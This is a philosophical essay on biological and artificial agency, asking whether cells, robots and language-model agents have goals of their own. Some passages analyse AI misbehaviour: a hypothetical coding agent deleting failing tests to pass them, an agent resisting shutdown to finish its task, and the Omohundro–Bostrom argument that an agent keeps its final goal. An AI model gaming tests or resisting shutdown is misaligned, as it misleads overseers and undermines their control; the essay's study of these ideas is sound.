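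They also doubt that anyone could test for it. To find out why a wound heals, researchers interfere with particular signals and cells and see what changes. Saying that the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail. No experiment can check whether the organism as a whole causes the healing, because nobody can interfere with the whole while leaving all the parts alone. They add that we can't work out which goal a system has from its behaviour alone. If a stem cell fails to develop and dies, we could say that it missed its goal or that dying was its goal.

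Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen a broad target. They mostly criticise people who think mechanisms and selection can't explain agency. They treat the theorists of self-maintenance more gently, because those theorists define agency by what goes on in cells and don't use it to explain those processes. But they conclude that this work could do without the word "agency".

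Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that describing a system in terms of goals can be shorter than spelling out its mechanism and can suggest hypotheses about how it works, though they also warn of the risks. This modest defence would satisfy someone who holds the explanatory view, but not someone who thinks that the cell has a real goal and the vacuum cleaner doesn't, because a description of the vacuum cleaner's goals can be short and useful too.

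Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes that an account of agency should both find a place for agency among the causes in nature and show that explanations can't do without it. Closure meets the first requirement fairly well, because biologists can trace which parts of a cell maintain which. It does worse on the second, because anyone who already knows how the enzymes, membrane and transport proteins work won't predict the cell's behaviour any better after learning that the cell has norms.

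However, selection and self-maintenance don't always give the same answer about whether a system has goals. The bacterium that chemists build from scratch has no ancestors, so selection hasn't given it any goals, but by the standard of self-maintenance it has them as soon as it starts running. Both views lead to the same predictions about its behaviour and differ on whether that behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, which suggests that this part of the dispute is philosophical and that no experiment will settle it.

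They also disagree about reproduction, which the selection account explains better. DiFrisco and Gawne describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and die soon after the breeding season. Males kept away from females live longer. If an animal's goals are whatever keeps it going, then either the male has no goal of mating or mating works against its goals. Some theorists answer that an organism's organisation continues in its offspring. But then the lineage is what maintains itself, and it is less clear that the goal belongs to the individual male.

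### Survival as a goal that nobody chose

Even if the theory survives all these objections and a bacterium does have the goal of keeping itself alive, it didn't choose this goal and can't give it up. If a goal assigned by someone else isn't a system's own because the system had no say in it, then survival seems not to be the bacterium's own goal for the same reason. Defenders can reply that no other agent imposed survival on the bacterium, so it isn't serving anyone else. That is true, and it distinguishes the bacterium from the torpedo, but it doesn't show that the bacterium governs itself.

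"Self-determination" has two meanings in this debate. When Mossio and Bich say that a cell determines itself, they mean that its parts produce and maintain the conditions on which they all depend. When we ask whether a student determines her own career, we are asking whether she can consider her goals and change them. The cell maintains itself but cannot revise its goals. Anyone who argues that real goals require self-maintenance, that self-maintenance is self-determination, and that real goals therefore require the student's kind of self-determination is using the word in two different senses.

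Barandiaran and Rama draw almost the same distinction. They say behaviour can be teleological without being intentional. An intentional agent can reshape its goals as well as pursue them, by committing to some and putting others aside. They think a baby reaching for the wrong box has a goal but, in that situation at least, can't control the pull of its habits well enough to count as a fully intentional agent. So two of the leading defenders of the view that goals come from self-maintenance agree that a system can have goals without being able to revise them.

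The student's kind of self-determination may have evolved gradually from self-maintenance, but that doesn't make self-maintenance a small amount of it. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, and it would explain nothing to say that the dinosaurs could already fly a little. A toddler also grows gradually into an adult, but a toddler's refusals are recognisably an early form of what adults do, whereas replacing worn-out enzymes is not.

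Self-maintenance and endorsement can even conflict. A hunger striker knows her body needs food and refuses it for a cause. She works against her metabolism, and probably against most of her habits. By the standard of endorsement, few goals could be more her own. A defender of self-maintenance can say that she is protecting another identity, such as that of a campaigner. But if "self-maintenance" can include letting one's body fail for a principle, applying the term to her adds little to saying that she is committed to the principle.

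It is harder to say whether anything could have the student's kind without the cell's. Dennett's hibernation robot might be talked out of its mission, though it needn't make or repair any of its own parts. Jonas and his successors would call this change of mind empty because nothing is at stake for the robot. But they would need to show that something can be at stake only for a system that could fall apart, and philosophers such as Nicholas Shea trace an agent's own purposes to other sources.

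## Autonomy in AI research, 1993 to 2026: agents that pursue goals and agents that could set them

By the mid-1990s, computer scientists were calling so many different programs "agents" that the word had lost almost all meaning. Many also used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) distinguished the two terms with definitions in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying what software should do.

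### From coffee cups to motivated robots

Luck and d'Inverno's hierarchy starts with objects. An object is anything that has features and can do things, even if it can only hold liquid. An agent is an object together with a goal, which may be somebody else's. A coffee cup becomes an agent when someone fills it, because it then serves her purpose, and goes back to being an object when it stands unused. A waiter who finds a half-full cup on a café table may take it for a customer's agent and leave it, or for a mere object and clear it away. The cup satisfies a goal but, on their account, need not possess one. Agency in this sense requires even less than goal-directedness, since a cup can be an agent even though it does nothing to correct itself if someone knocks it over.

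If every agent got its goal from another agent, the chain would never end. In Luck and d'Inverno's account, the chain ends with autonomous agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals but doesn't itself describe a state of the world to bring about. Greed, for example, may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

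Luck and d'Inverno imagine a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Most of the time, achievement leads it to generate goals of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, hunger makes it replace these with the goal of recharging. When it is close to overheating, self-preservation makes it pause. They call such a robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its circumstances and nobody imposes them.

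But somebody decided that achievement would mean fitting tyres. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative", meaning that the robot doesn't derive them from anything more basic. The robot needn't have chosen them, though, and the factory's engineers could have installed all three. The robot is like the heating system in which one loop changes another loop's set-point but can't change its own.

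Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later wrote, in a chapter of *Autonomy*, that we can regard motivations as innate. They describe how the strength of a motivation varies. Hunger, for example, grows the longer an agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The 1995 framework also allows motivations to change as the environment changes. But neither account has the agent consider whether a motivation is good to have. Luck and d'Inverno also acknowledge that they haven't explained how motivations produce goals.

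The hierarchy does separate autonomy from independence. Other researchers had measured an agent's autonomy by its share in making decisions, so an agent that decided alone had the most. Luck and colleagues point out that an agent can depend on others to achieve a goal that it generated itself. That seems right. The person with severe paralysis, for example, decides what to do with her life but may depend on others to carry it out.

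### Boden's three dimensions

Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all or nothing, but the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought it came in degrees. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden 1993), which became a book chapter in 1996, starts with two conflicting intuitions. One is that a creature has less autonomy the more its surroundings determine what it does. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had explained an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it, which makes the ant seem controlled by the terrain. The other intuition, held by some robot builders, is that a machine lacks autonomy when it follows a plan that somebody wrote in advance. They considered their own insect-like robots autonomous because the robots' physical structure suited them to respond directly to their surroundings.

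Boden tries to reconcile the two by measuring control along three dimensions. The first is how much a creature's behaviour depends on its own past as well as its present surroundings. Dretske's jay, which has learned to avoid orange butterflies, would score higher on this dimension than the newly hatched cuckoo.

The second dimension is how far the controlling mechanisms arose by themselves instead of coming from outside. Boden's example is Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of a flock of birds. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours and moves towards their centre. When the flock meets an obstacle, it splits and re-forms on the far side, although there is no rule about flocks.

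The third is how far the system can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. Boden thought older AI programs, which planned on several levels, were the best models of this.

The first two dimensions have little to do with who sets the goals. Boden describes simulated robots whose control networks evolved over many generations. If a robot could do its task by sight alone, its network might lose its connections to the whiskers and use the spare units for vision. No engineer designed that arrangement, but the experimenters had chosen the task. The third dimension is closer to self-determination, though it depends on what the system can change, because a program that revises its plans may still be unable to revise the goals they serve.

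### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Artificial life researchers, who build systems with some of the properties of living things, disagreed over whether robots differ from animals in kind or only in degree. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, suggest that the two sides were studying different properties. Behavioural autonomy is the ability to interact with the environment in a stable or flexible way, and a system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is. A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces its own identity, as a cell does by making the parts and boundary that set it apart. Robots and animals can differ by degree in behavioural autonomy, while only animals have constitutive autonomy.

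Behavioural autonomy can be very easy to achieve. One author in the field applied the word "autonomous" even to remotely controlled robots, and wrote that a thermostat has an overriding concern with what to do next. Froese and colleagues think that words like "concern" and "goal", when used this way, are generally loose metaphors.

Froese and colleagues accepted that robots had become more behaviourally autonomous since the early 1990s. But most of the research dealt with satisfying constraints that the experimenters had set. For example, someone simulating an animal might write a rule that it dies when its energy reaches zero. The simulated animal needs food only because of that rule, whereas a real animal would starve without one. Froese and colleagues wanted more research into how such constraints could arise from a system's own workings. That would make machines more like bacteria, but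 no more like a student who can reconsider her career.

### Choosing what to practise

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers write the function that computes the reward, and normally choose the tasks too. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys systems that generate their own tasks. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

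In their formalism, a goal has two parts:

*g* = (*z*, *R*)

Here *z* is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates where a block should be or the words "find a red object", and *R* is a function that measures progress towards the goal. In ordinary learning with many goals, engineers supply both *z* and *R*. An autotelic agent generates its own goals, tries to reach them, and rewards itself according to *R*. *z* works like the customer's shopping list in Anscombe's example, because the agent acts to make the world match it.

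Some self-motivated programs have no goals in this sense. They get a reward for encountering things they failed to predict, which makes them explore. Colas and colleagues call this knowledge-based motivation and point out that it doesn't involve representing a goal.

Suppose that designers build a robot arm to practise whichever goal it has made the most progress on over the past week. Its success rate has risen from 97% to 98% at touching a block and from 30% to 45% at stacking two blocks, and has stayed at zero at catching a ball, so it practises stacking. Once it can stack blocks nearly every time, it stops improving and moves on to something else. After a year it may have skills that nobody thought of. But it has no way to assess whether improvement is worth pursuing, because its designers fixed improvement as the criterion for choosing goals.

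*Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the same point about this whole line of research. It lists signals that such systems use, including prediction error, novelty and learning progress, and notes that engineers still define what counts as progress.

Children don't choose to find new things interesting either, so built-in curiosity can't be enough to rule out self-determination. But an adult can decide that her curiosity about her neighbours' private lives is bad and try to ignore it, whereas the robot arm doesn't evaluate its reward in this way.

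In a later experiment, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model access to files and told it to propose a task whenever the user didn't supply one. It could also replace a task that the user had supplied. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which such exercises are common. Nobody told the model to write a calculator, but nothing suggests that it had any reason to want one. It solved its tasks very well, but it sometimes repeated one because it hadn't recorded it, and it explored the files only when its instructions encouraged it to.

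### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent machine would keep the final goal it started with. Totschnig, who disagrees, sets out their reasoning in a form that comes to this:

1. A rational agent evaluates every action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make it less likely that the agent achieves it.
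3. So a rational agent will never change its final goal.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It expects to make 100 if it keeps this goal. If it switches to valuing staples, it expects to make 500 staples and only 10 paperclips. After the switch it would be very pleased with 500 staples, but it has to decide before the switch, when staples are worth nothing to it:

value of keeping the goal = 100 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 100

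value of switching = 10 × 1 + 500 × 0 = 10

It therefore keeps its goal. People sometimes reason in the same way. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if they knew they would feel fine about it afterwards.

The second step isn't always true. If a staple company promised to make 200 paperclips in return for the switch, the agent would expect 210 paperclips from switching and should accept. Bostrom allowed for exceptions of this kind. So the argument shows only that such an agent won't change its final goal unless the change serves the goal it already has. It would never give up the goal on the grounds that paperclips weren't worth making.

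One objection is that people change what they live for. Someone may give up a political cause she has devoted her life to and turn to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left us with a jumble of instincts and social influences and no single final goal, and that a well-designed machine needn't be like that. Bostrom also holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could still have making paperclips as its final goal.

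### Goals that depend on beliefs

Totschnig thinks these replies have some force, but that the argument wrongly assumes an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world. The first connection is that what the goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. A powerful enough paperclip agent could use up all the world's paper, and everyone who might clip it, in making more paperclips. It would then have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paperclip when there is nothing left to clip. If it decides the wire doesn't count, it has a reason to stop well before that point.

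Its makers could try to prevent this by specifying the alloy, shape and size of each object. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. If someone had ordered us two centuries ago to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, we would now have to work out how to respond. We could declare the order impossible or ask what that person would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

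He counts this kind of reinterpretation as full autonomy, because the agent determines for itself what its goal will be. That is too generous in simple cases. A courier with a letter for "the mayor" will take it to a different person if she learns that a new mayor has been elected, but she hasn't set her own goal. The phlogiston case is more persuasive because the facts don't settle how to interpret the order. The agent has to choose, and may have to use standards that nobody gave it.

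Totschnig's second point is about whether the goal is valid. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that it could justify by values it recognised. He expects the agent to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

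This is the weaker of Totschnig's arguments, although he calls it incontrovertible. An agent could know everything about human ideas of justification and use that knowledge only to predict people who might interfere with its factory. Understanding that a goal lacks support doesn't automatically make anyone drop it. And if values come from the agent's own will, as in the last of the four theories, an agent that wills nothing but paperclips might find its goal confirmed. Totschnig could reply that such an agent doesn't really understand what a goal is, but then he would be building his conclusion into the definition of a general intelligence.

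### Imperfect agents and abstract goals

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020). Dennis agrees that AI systems may change their goals, but for more practical reasons. Working out the best action can take too long, so a system may settle for one that is good enough. Suppose the paperclip agent accepts the first plan expected to produce at least eight paperclips. If keeping its goal is expected to produce 100 paperclips and switching goals is expected to produce 10, it might do either, depending on which plan it considers first.

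An agent that does look for the best option can still change its goal by mistake, since no model of the world is perfect and the agent may not foresee that an action will have this effect. Dennis also points out that many AI planners don't maximise anything. They aim for a particular state, such as having enough paperclips, and either reach it or don't.

These are good reasons to doubt that a real machine would keep its goal forever, but they aren't yet reasons to call it self-determining. An agent that loses its goal through a bad prediction is like a person whose character changes after a head injury. An agent that changes its goal because it happens to consider the staples plan first has changed it for no reason, so the objections to chance as a source of freedom apply.

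In her other argument, Dennis imagines a machine whose fixed top-level goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until it judges that the world has enough, then adopts a different goal. Totschnig would presumably deny that it is fully autonomous, because it can't change its top-level goal. Dennis isn't so sure, and thinks many people would describe its behaviour as fully autonomous.

She has a point, because the more abstract a fixed goal is, the more it leaves the agent to decide. A machine with the goal of making paperclips can decide little except how to make them. A machine with the fixed goal of doing whatever is most worth doing would have to work out nearly everything for itself. Many people permanently have something like that goal, and we don't usually think it prevents them from governing their own lives.

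Dennis also questions whether a machine must acquire its values for itself. Programmers have already designed systems in which one component represents ethical rules and can veto another's proposals. If such values could guide a machine's choice of goals, the machine might be fully autonomous even though people had given it those values. It would resemble someone who thinks for herself using principles she learned from her parents, at least if she can also question those principles.

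### Logic and storage

In the paperclip example, an agent judges everything by one fixed goal, predicts correctly and always takes the best option. It follows logically that the agent won't choose to undermine that goal. Totschnig and Dennis accept this inference but deny that real agents have to meet these conditions.

Whether an agent meets them depends partly on how it stores its goal. One machine might have the goal of increasing the number on a counter, written in a part of the program that learning can't change. It could learn a great deal of physics and philosophy and still pursue the same goal. A second machine might store the words "make paperclips" and interpret them using everything it knows, as Totschnig imagines. Its goal could shift as its understanding grew, even though the words stayed the same. In a third, a tendency to make paperclips might be spread through the same network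 that stores the machine's knowledge. Further training could change that tendency without the machine deciding to change it.

So whether a particular machine's goal is separate from its beliefs is an engineering question. Engineers can't settle whether an agent that sees no justification for its goal thereby has a reason to abandon it, or how much an agent must be able to revise before we call it self-determining. Philosophers disagree about the same questions when the agent is a person.

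### A life-plan of one's own

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler asks what a machine would need before we should worry about it adopting goals opposed to ours. He finds Boden's dimensions useful because they show how autonomy could be built up from mechanisms, but he doesn't think they go far enough. He thinks a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own plan for its life and change that plan in light of experience.

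This would exclude the tyre-fitting robot, which switches between goals but has no plan that includes them. It may also exclude some people, since many adults make decisions as they come up and have never planned their lives. It would be safer to require only the ability to form such a plan, which is how Wheeler puts it.

He admits that it is hard to say what makes a plan the agent's own, or whether making one requires consciousness. He suggests starting with the smaller problem of whether a machine could add new values and desires to those that govern its behaviour. Some researchers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which adjusts probabilities in response to evidence, and AI systems have long used such methods.

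Suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that she would enjoy being a doctor. She then has a miserable week on a hospital ward, and a week like that is twice as likely if she wouldn't enjoy the job. The new probability is

0.7 × 1 ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 0.54

A second miserable week would bring it down to about 0.37. This is a sensible way to learn whether medicine would make her happy, and a machine could do the same calculation. But it doesn't show how much her happiness should matter compared with her patients' health. To revise that weighting, she needs to know what would count as evidence that one thing matters more than another, which the formula doesn't provide. So Wheeler's smaller problem is tractable when a value rests on factual predictions, but otherwise it's about as hard as the original one.

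### Who answers for what a machine does

Philosophers have also used the origin of a machine's goals to decide who is responsible for its behaviour. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa discusses a program that monitors people's mental health and learns from what they tell it. In uncertain cases, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to get help. The program may learn on its own which remarks are warning signs, but it does so because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa accepts that AI systems can set goals, but regards these as sub-goals of goals that people gave them. She grants such systems a minimal kind of agency but denies that they pursue goals of their own.

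Other writers had worried about a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns to do something its programmers neither planned nor could have prevented, it may seem that nobody is to blame. Popa thinks the gap appears only if we forget what the machine was for. One of her examples is a robot toy that learns to run around the flat and injures a child. Its purpose was to entertain the child, and a toy shouldn't endanger a child to do that. We can therefore ask whether its designers took enough care over safety, and whether the institutions that approved it did their job.

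This is a sensible approach to responsibility, but it doesn't depend on whose goals the machine has. An employer can be responsible for failing to supervise an employee, even though the employee has his own goals. The claim about ownership needs separate support, because a goal that started with somebody else can become one's own, as it did for the cerebellar patient with the glass. Popa's case is stronger for the monitoring program, which has no way to accept or refuse the purpose its designers gave it.

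The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot's history would keep it from being autonomous even if it had every ability that a responsible agent needs. They rely on Mele's view that a value isn't a person's own if someone installed it by bypassing her control over her mental life. Engineers give a robot its values in much the same way that the dean's brainwashers gave Beth hers.

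One objection is that upbringing installs values too. Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for hitting long before the children can judge whether sharing is a good idea. Hakli and Mäkelä's defenders could answer that parents have much less control over the result than engineers do, but it isn't clear why that should matter. If parents somehow knew exactly how to raise a kind child, her kindness would be no less her own.

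Unlike Beth, a newly built robot has no earlier values to lose, so it is more like Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed. On Mele's account, it also matters whether the person can now shed the value, and robots could differ greatly in this. One that could examine its installed values and give them up would be in much the same position as an adult who had a strict upbringing. The paperclip agent couldn't do this because it can judge paperclips only by how many there are, and it would have the same limitation if it had come about without a builder.

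## Language-model agents, 2023 to 2026: do they act for purposes of their own?

Programmers now use language-model agents every day, though nobody has built the paperclip agent. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner tells an agent to fix the fault. The agent reads the shop's code, finds that one function resends the payment request whenever the network is slow, rewrites the function, and runs the tests until they pass. On some recent accounts, this agent acted of its own free will, while on others the only goal was the owner's, and the agent had none.

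### Free will as the best explanation

Christian List says that an AI system has free will if the best explanation of what it does treats it as an intentional agent that has alternative possibilities to choose from and causal control over its actions. An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

Some critics deny that language models have beliefs, because the models give inconsistent answers to different users and may only be producing text that statistically fits their training. List replies, drawing on work by Levinstein and Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text could still form states that work like beliefs, since representing the world accurately makes text easier to predict. He also cites an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that remained stable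 when the wording of the prompt changed. This is good evidence for stable internal states, but a belief also has to guide action. The repair agent is better evidence of that, because what it finds out about the code affects which function it edits.

List argues that explaining a system's behaviour by its goals assumes that it has alternatives, because the explanation describes the system as evaluating several options in light of its goals and choosing one. The repair agent could have patched the function or asked the owner for advice. List counts these as real options even if the computation is deterministic, because both are open at the level at which we describe the agent's choices.

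His test for causal control has two parts. If someone raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee, the intention to vote "yes" controls the movement if both of these are true:

1. Without the intention, the arm would have stayed down.
2. With the same intention in other similar circumstances, the arm would still have gone up.

We could try this on the repair agent by running it 200 times. Suppose it plans to rewrite the function in 100 runs and does so in 97 of them. In the other 100 it plans something else, and rewrites the function in only 2. The plan then makes the difference that List is looking for. The numbers inside the network would explain the rewriting less well, since many different sets of numbers could go with the same plan. But if the agent rewrote the function equally often whatever it planned, it would be like the kleptomaniac who steals no matter what she concludes.

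List doesn't attribute free will to everything we could describe as a choosing agent. We could say that a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, but we can explain it at least as well as a mechanical device. He says the same of a simple chess computer. In his view, a system has free will only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it better than the alternatives do, which may be true of an AI system too complicated for us to explain in any other practical way.

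This seems to make the repair agent's freedom depend on our ignorance, since it might lose its free will if engineers found an easy way to explain its edits mechanically. List can avoid this result because he also allows a more realist version of his view, in which successfully explaining an agent's behaviour in terms of choices is only evidence that it makes them. On that version, a new mechanical explanation might weaken our evidence that the agent makes choices without changing whether it does.

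Neither part of the test for control depends on where the goal came from. The agent's plan can determine what it edits even though the owner decided that it should fix the checkout page. List also rejects the idea that free will requires control over everything that shaped one's preferences, since no person has such control. So his conditions can establish whether the agent controls what it does, but not whether it has any say in the purpose it acts for.

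We could use List's method to ask about that too. Once we know what the owner typed, adding that the agent made the repair its own project explains nothing more. It would be different if the agent discovered that the shop was deliberately charging people twice and refused to go on. The owner's instruction wouldn't explain the refusal, so we would have to mention something else the agent was acting on, such as a principle it had acquired in training. Whether that principle was the agent's own would be a further question, like the one about Beth's new values.

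### A Minecraft player and an imaginary drone

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies Dennett's and List's ideas to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. He says such an agent creates its own goals, breaks them into plans, and adjusts its tactics as it gets feedback. According to Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will* (2025), he studied Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone with the abilities of modern unmanned aircraft. The Debrief reports that he concluded both meet all three conditions, and that we "need to assume they have free will" to understand and predict the latest AI agents.

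Spitenik illustrates what a free machine would be like, but it is imaginary, so Voyager is better evidence about real machines. Voyager decides for itself whether to look for iron or build a furnace next, and nobody could predict its play without considering what it is trying to make. But its builders told its language model to suggest tasks that would lead it to discover as many different things as possible, and the goals Voyager creates are ways of doing that. It has more freedom than the repair agent to choose its tasks, but apparently no more freedom to choose whether discovery is worth pursuing.

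*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, which is roughly the same as operational autonomy. It proposes three levels instead. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed ends flexibly. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals in light of values, and moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well. The paper puts every current AI system at the first level.

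List could reply that his conditions aren't the same as operational autonomy. A thermostat may run for twenty years without help, and he still denies that it has free will. The repair agent might need the owner's permission for every edit and still choose which edits to propose. He could add that the paper relies partly on Robert Kane's demand that a free agent be the ultimate source of its own ends, a demand that probably nobody meets.

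List will find it harder to dismiss the requirement that a system be able to revise its ultimate goals, because people sometimes revise theirs, and a system could satisfy all his conditions without being able to do so. The objection therefore succeeds if "free will" includes self-determination. The claim that revising ultimate goals requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride is less convincing. Part of the evidence for it is that people tend to ascribe free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. Perhaps only something with feelings can care about a value, but we can't find out by asking people how they react to robots.

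### Purposes from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea instead distinguishes AI agents from organisms by where their purposes come from. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026), which introduces his paper in *Mind & Language*, he accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he thinks they currently act for purposes imposed from outside, whereas living agents have purposes of their own.

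Shea thinks purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way that doesn't yet happen in AI systems. He doesn't think this difference is due to organisms being made of living matter. Goal-directed behaviour can't be enough by itself, since AI agents already show plenty of it. The shop owner wanted the fault fixed before the agent did anything, whereas nobody had a purpose in mind for the first bacteria. Shea sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop purposes of their own. He also thinks we have a choice, because we could keep making AI systems more powerful as tools while leaving living things as the only source of purpose.

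Shea holds that an AI system is not acting for a purpose of its own even when it pursues goals nobody wanted. Suppose the repair agent gets the tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail. This might happen because training rewarded the model for passing tests, so it learned to pursue passing tests instead of working code. The agent is no longer doing what the owner wants, but a goal doesn't become the agent's own just because it isn't anybody else's. The same is true of the torpedo that turns back towards the submarine that fired it.

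It is less clear that anyone *imposed* the goal of passing tests by any means. Nobody intended the agent to have this goal, so it was imposed only in the sense that something outside the agent produced it. In that sense, natural selection imposed the bacterium's goals too. So the difference between the agent and the bacterium can't simply be where their goals came from. Shea's view therefore depends on his positive claim that purposes arise in organisms in a special way.

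In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Willem Fourie (2025) also treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose designers impose their ends. He regards instrumental goals such as self-preservation and gaining resources as structural features that we should manage, not failures that we could eliminate. The repair agent, for example, might try to avoid being switched off because it can't finish the repair if it isn't running. That would look like an animal protecting itself. But if the repair was its only reason, it would have no objection to being switched off afterwards, whereas an animal doesn't become indifferent to its survival when it finishes a task.

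A machine that developed its own purposes, in Shea's sense, might still be like the bacterium, which has its own goals but no control over what they are.

### Working against oneself

An agent can have many goals and achieve none of them because they conflict. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency have paid too little attention to this. People who follow Dennett attribute goals to a system based on its pattern of behaviour. This guarantees some coherence, because a system that constantly undid its own work wouldn't show a pattern that made sense. Realists look for internal representations that produce the behaviour, and a system could contain many that conflict. Shea therefore thinks realists should add coherence as a separate requirement.

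In *Representation and Agency*, Shea describes someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. He can partly satisfy both desires if he weighs them fairly consistently. If their relative importance kept changing, he might embarrass himself with one plateful and then go hungry to make up for it.

The repair agent could have a similar problem if the owner wants the checkout page to be both safe and fast. It might add a safety check that takes 50 milliseconds, then remove it ten steps later to save 50 milliseconds. Each edit makes sense given the agent's aim at that moment, but the two together achieve nothing. Shea thinks the danger grows as systems choose what to do in more complex ways, so engineers will have to design or train AI agents to be coherent. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, since human beings are often quite incoherent.

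A system probably needs some unity of purpose to govern its goals. Watson pointed out that a person who rejected all her values at once would have nothing left to judge them by, and a system whose priorities changed with the wording of each message would be in much the same position. But unity doesn't make a system's purposes its own. Every move a chess computer makes serves the goal of winning, which its programmers chose.

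The answer also depends on which system we mean, because one language model may be running thousands of agents at once, some of them for rival shops. List says that free will would belong to the whole choice-making system and not to the computer that runs it. If that is right, an agent fixing one shop's checkout page could have a unified purpose for an afternoon, even though the model inside it is also serving people who want incompatible things. The agent would have little time to reconsider its life, but List's conditions don't require it to.

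### Five scores instead of one

Leonard Dung thinks "Is it an agent?" is too crude a question. His *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives each system a profile on five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. His examples of language models were chatbots that only answered prompts with text, and he concluded that language models without additional tools lack autonomy and efficacy. The repair agent does better by the same definitions.

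| Dimension | What raises the score | How the repair agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same outcome in many situations; choosing actions by the value of what they lead to | Well, if it changes course when the outcome stops being worthwhile |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without anyone's prompting; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Poorly at starting, since it waits for an instruction; better at learning as it works |
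| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | Well within the shop's software, but it can't act on physical things directly |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Well |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or revise them | Disputed |

Dung distinguishes habits from a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, and psychologists have a way to tell them apart. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, became ill after eating the pellets. The rats pressed less when they returned to the lever, which suggests that they had been pressing it to get the pellets and not just out of habit. We could tell the repair agent halfway through its work that the shop is closing for good tonight. If the agent carried on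 regardless, it would seem to be acting out of habit. If it stopped, or asked whether the repair still mattered, it would be responding to the value of the outcome, though this would be the outcome's value to the owner.

Dung's "autonomy" isn't self-determination. If the owner connected the agent to a timer so that it looked for faults every night without a prompt, its autonomy score would presumably rise, but it would have no more influence over its goals. List also gives little weight to the fact that many AI systems wait for prompts. He compares them to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it is awake.

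In Dung's scheme, the closest thing to self-determination is the top of the intentionality dimension, where a system can reflect on its reasons and reject them. He thinks a system must be goal-directed to some extent to score on any of the other dimensions, but that these other dimensions are conceptually independent of one another. A system could therefore pursue goals for months without supervision and be unable to question them. This supports the separability view, although it doesn't refute the claim that such a system has no *real* goals.

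### Goals on the inside, and authority on the outside

Two papers from 2026 would classify the repair agent by almost opposite methods. *Critique of Agent Model*, by Eric Xing and his collaborators, distinguishes "agentic" systems from "agentive" ones. An agentic system owes its competence to a workflow that engineers have built around it, while an agentive system has its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning inside itself. The paper proposes a design for an agentive system that would break large goals into smaller ones, simulate what might happen using a separately trained model of the world, and direct its own learning. The repair agent looks agentic by this standard, because somebody put a language model in a loop and gave it tools, memory and an instruction.

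Moving a goal inside a system doesn't change whose goal it is. Suppose that, instead of typing an instruction to prevent double charges, the owner has the model trained until preventing them is its standing goal. The goal is then internal, but the owner still chose it. Similarly, a forgetful person's plans are still hers when she keeps them in a notebook. Internal goals may still help with self-determination, because a system can revise its goals only if it can represent and alter them. But a system with that ability may or may not revise its goals for reasons of its own.

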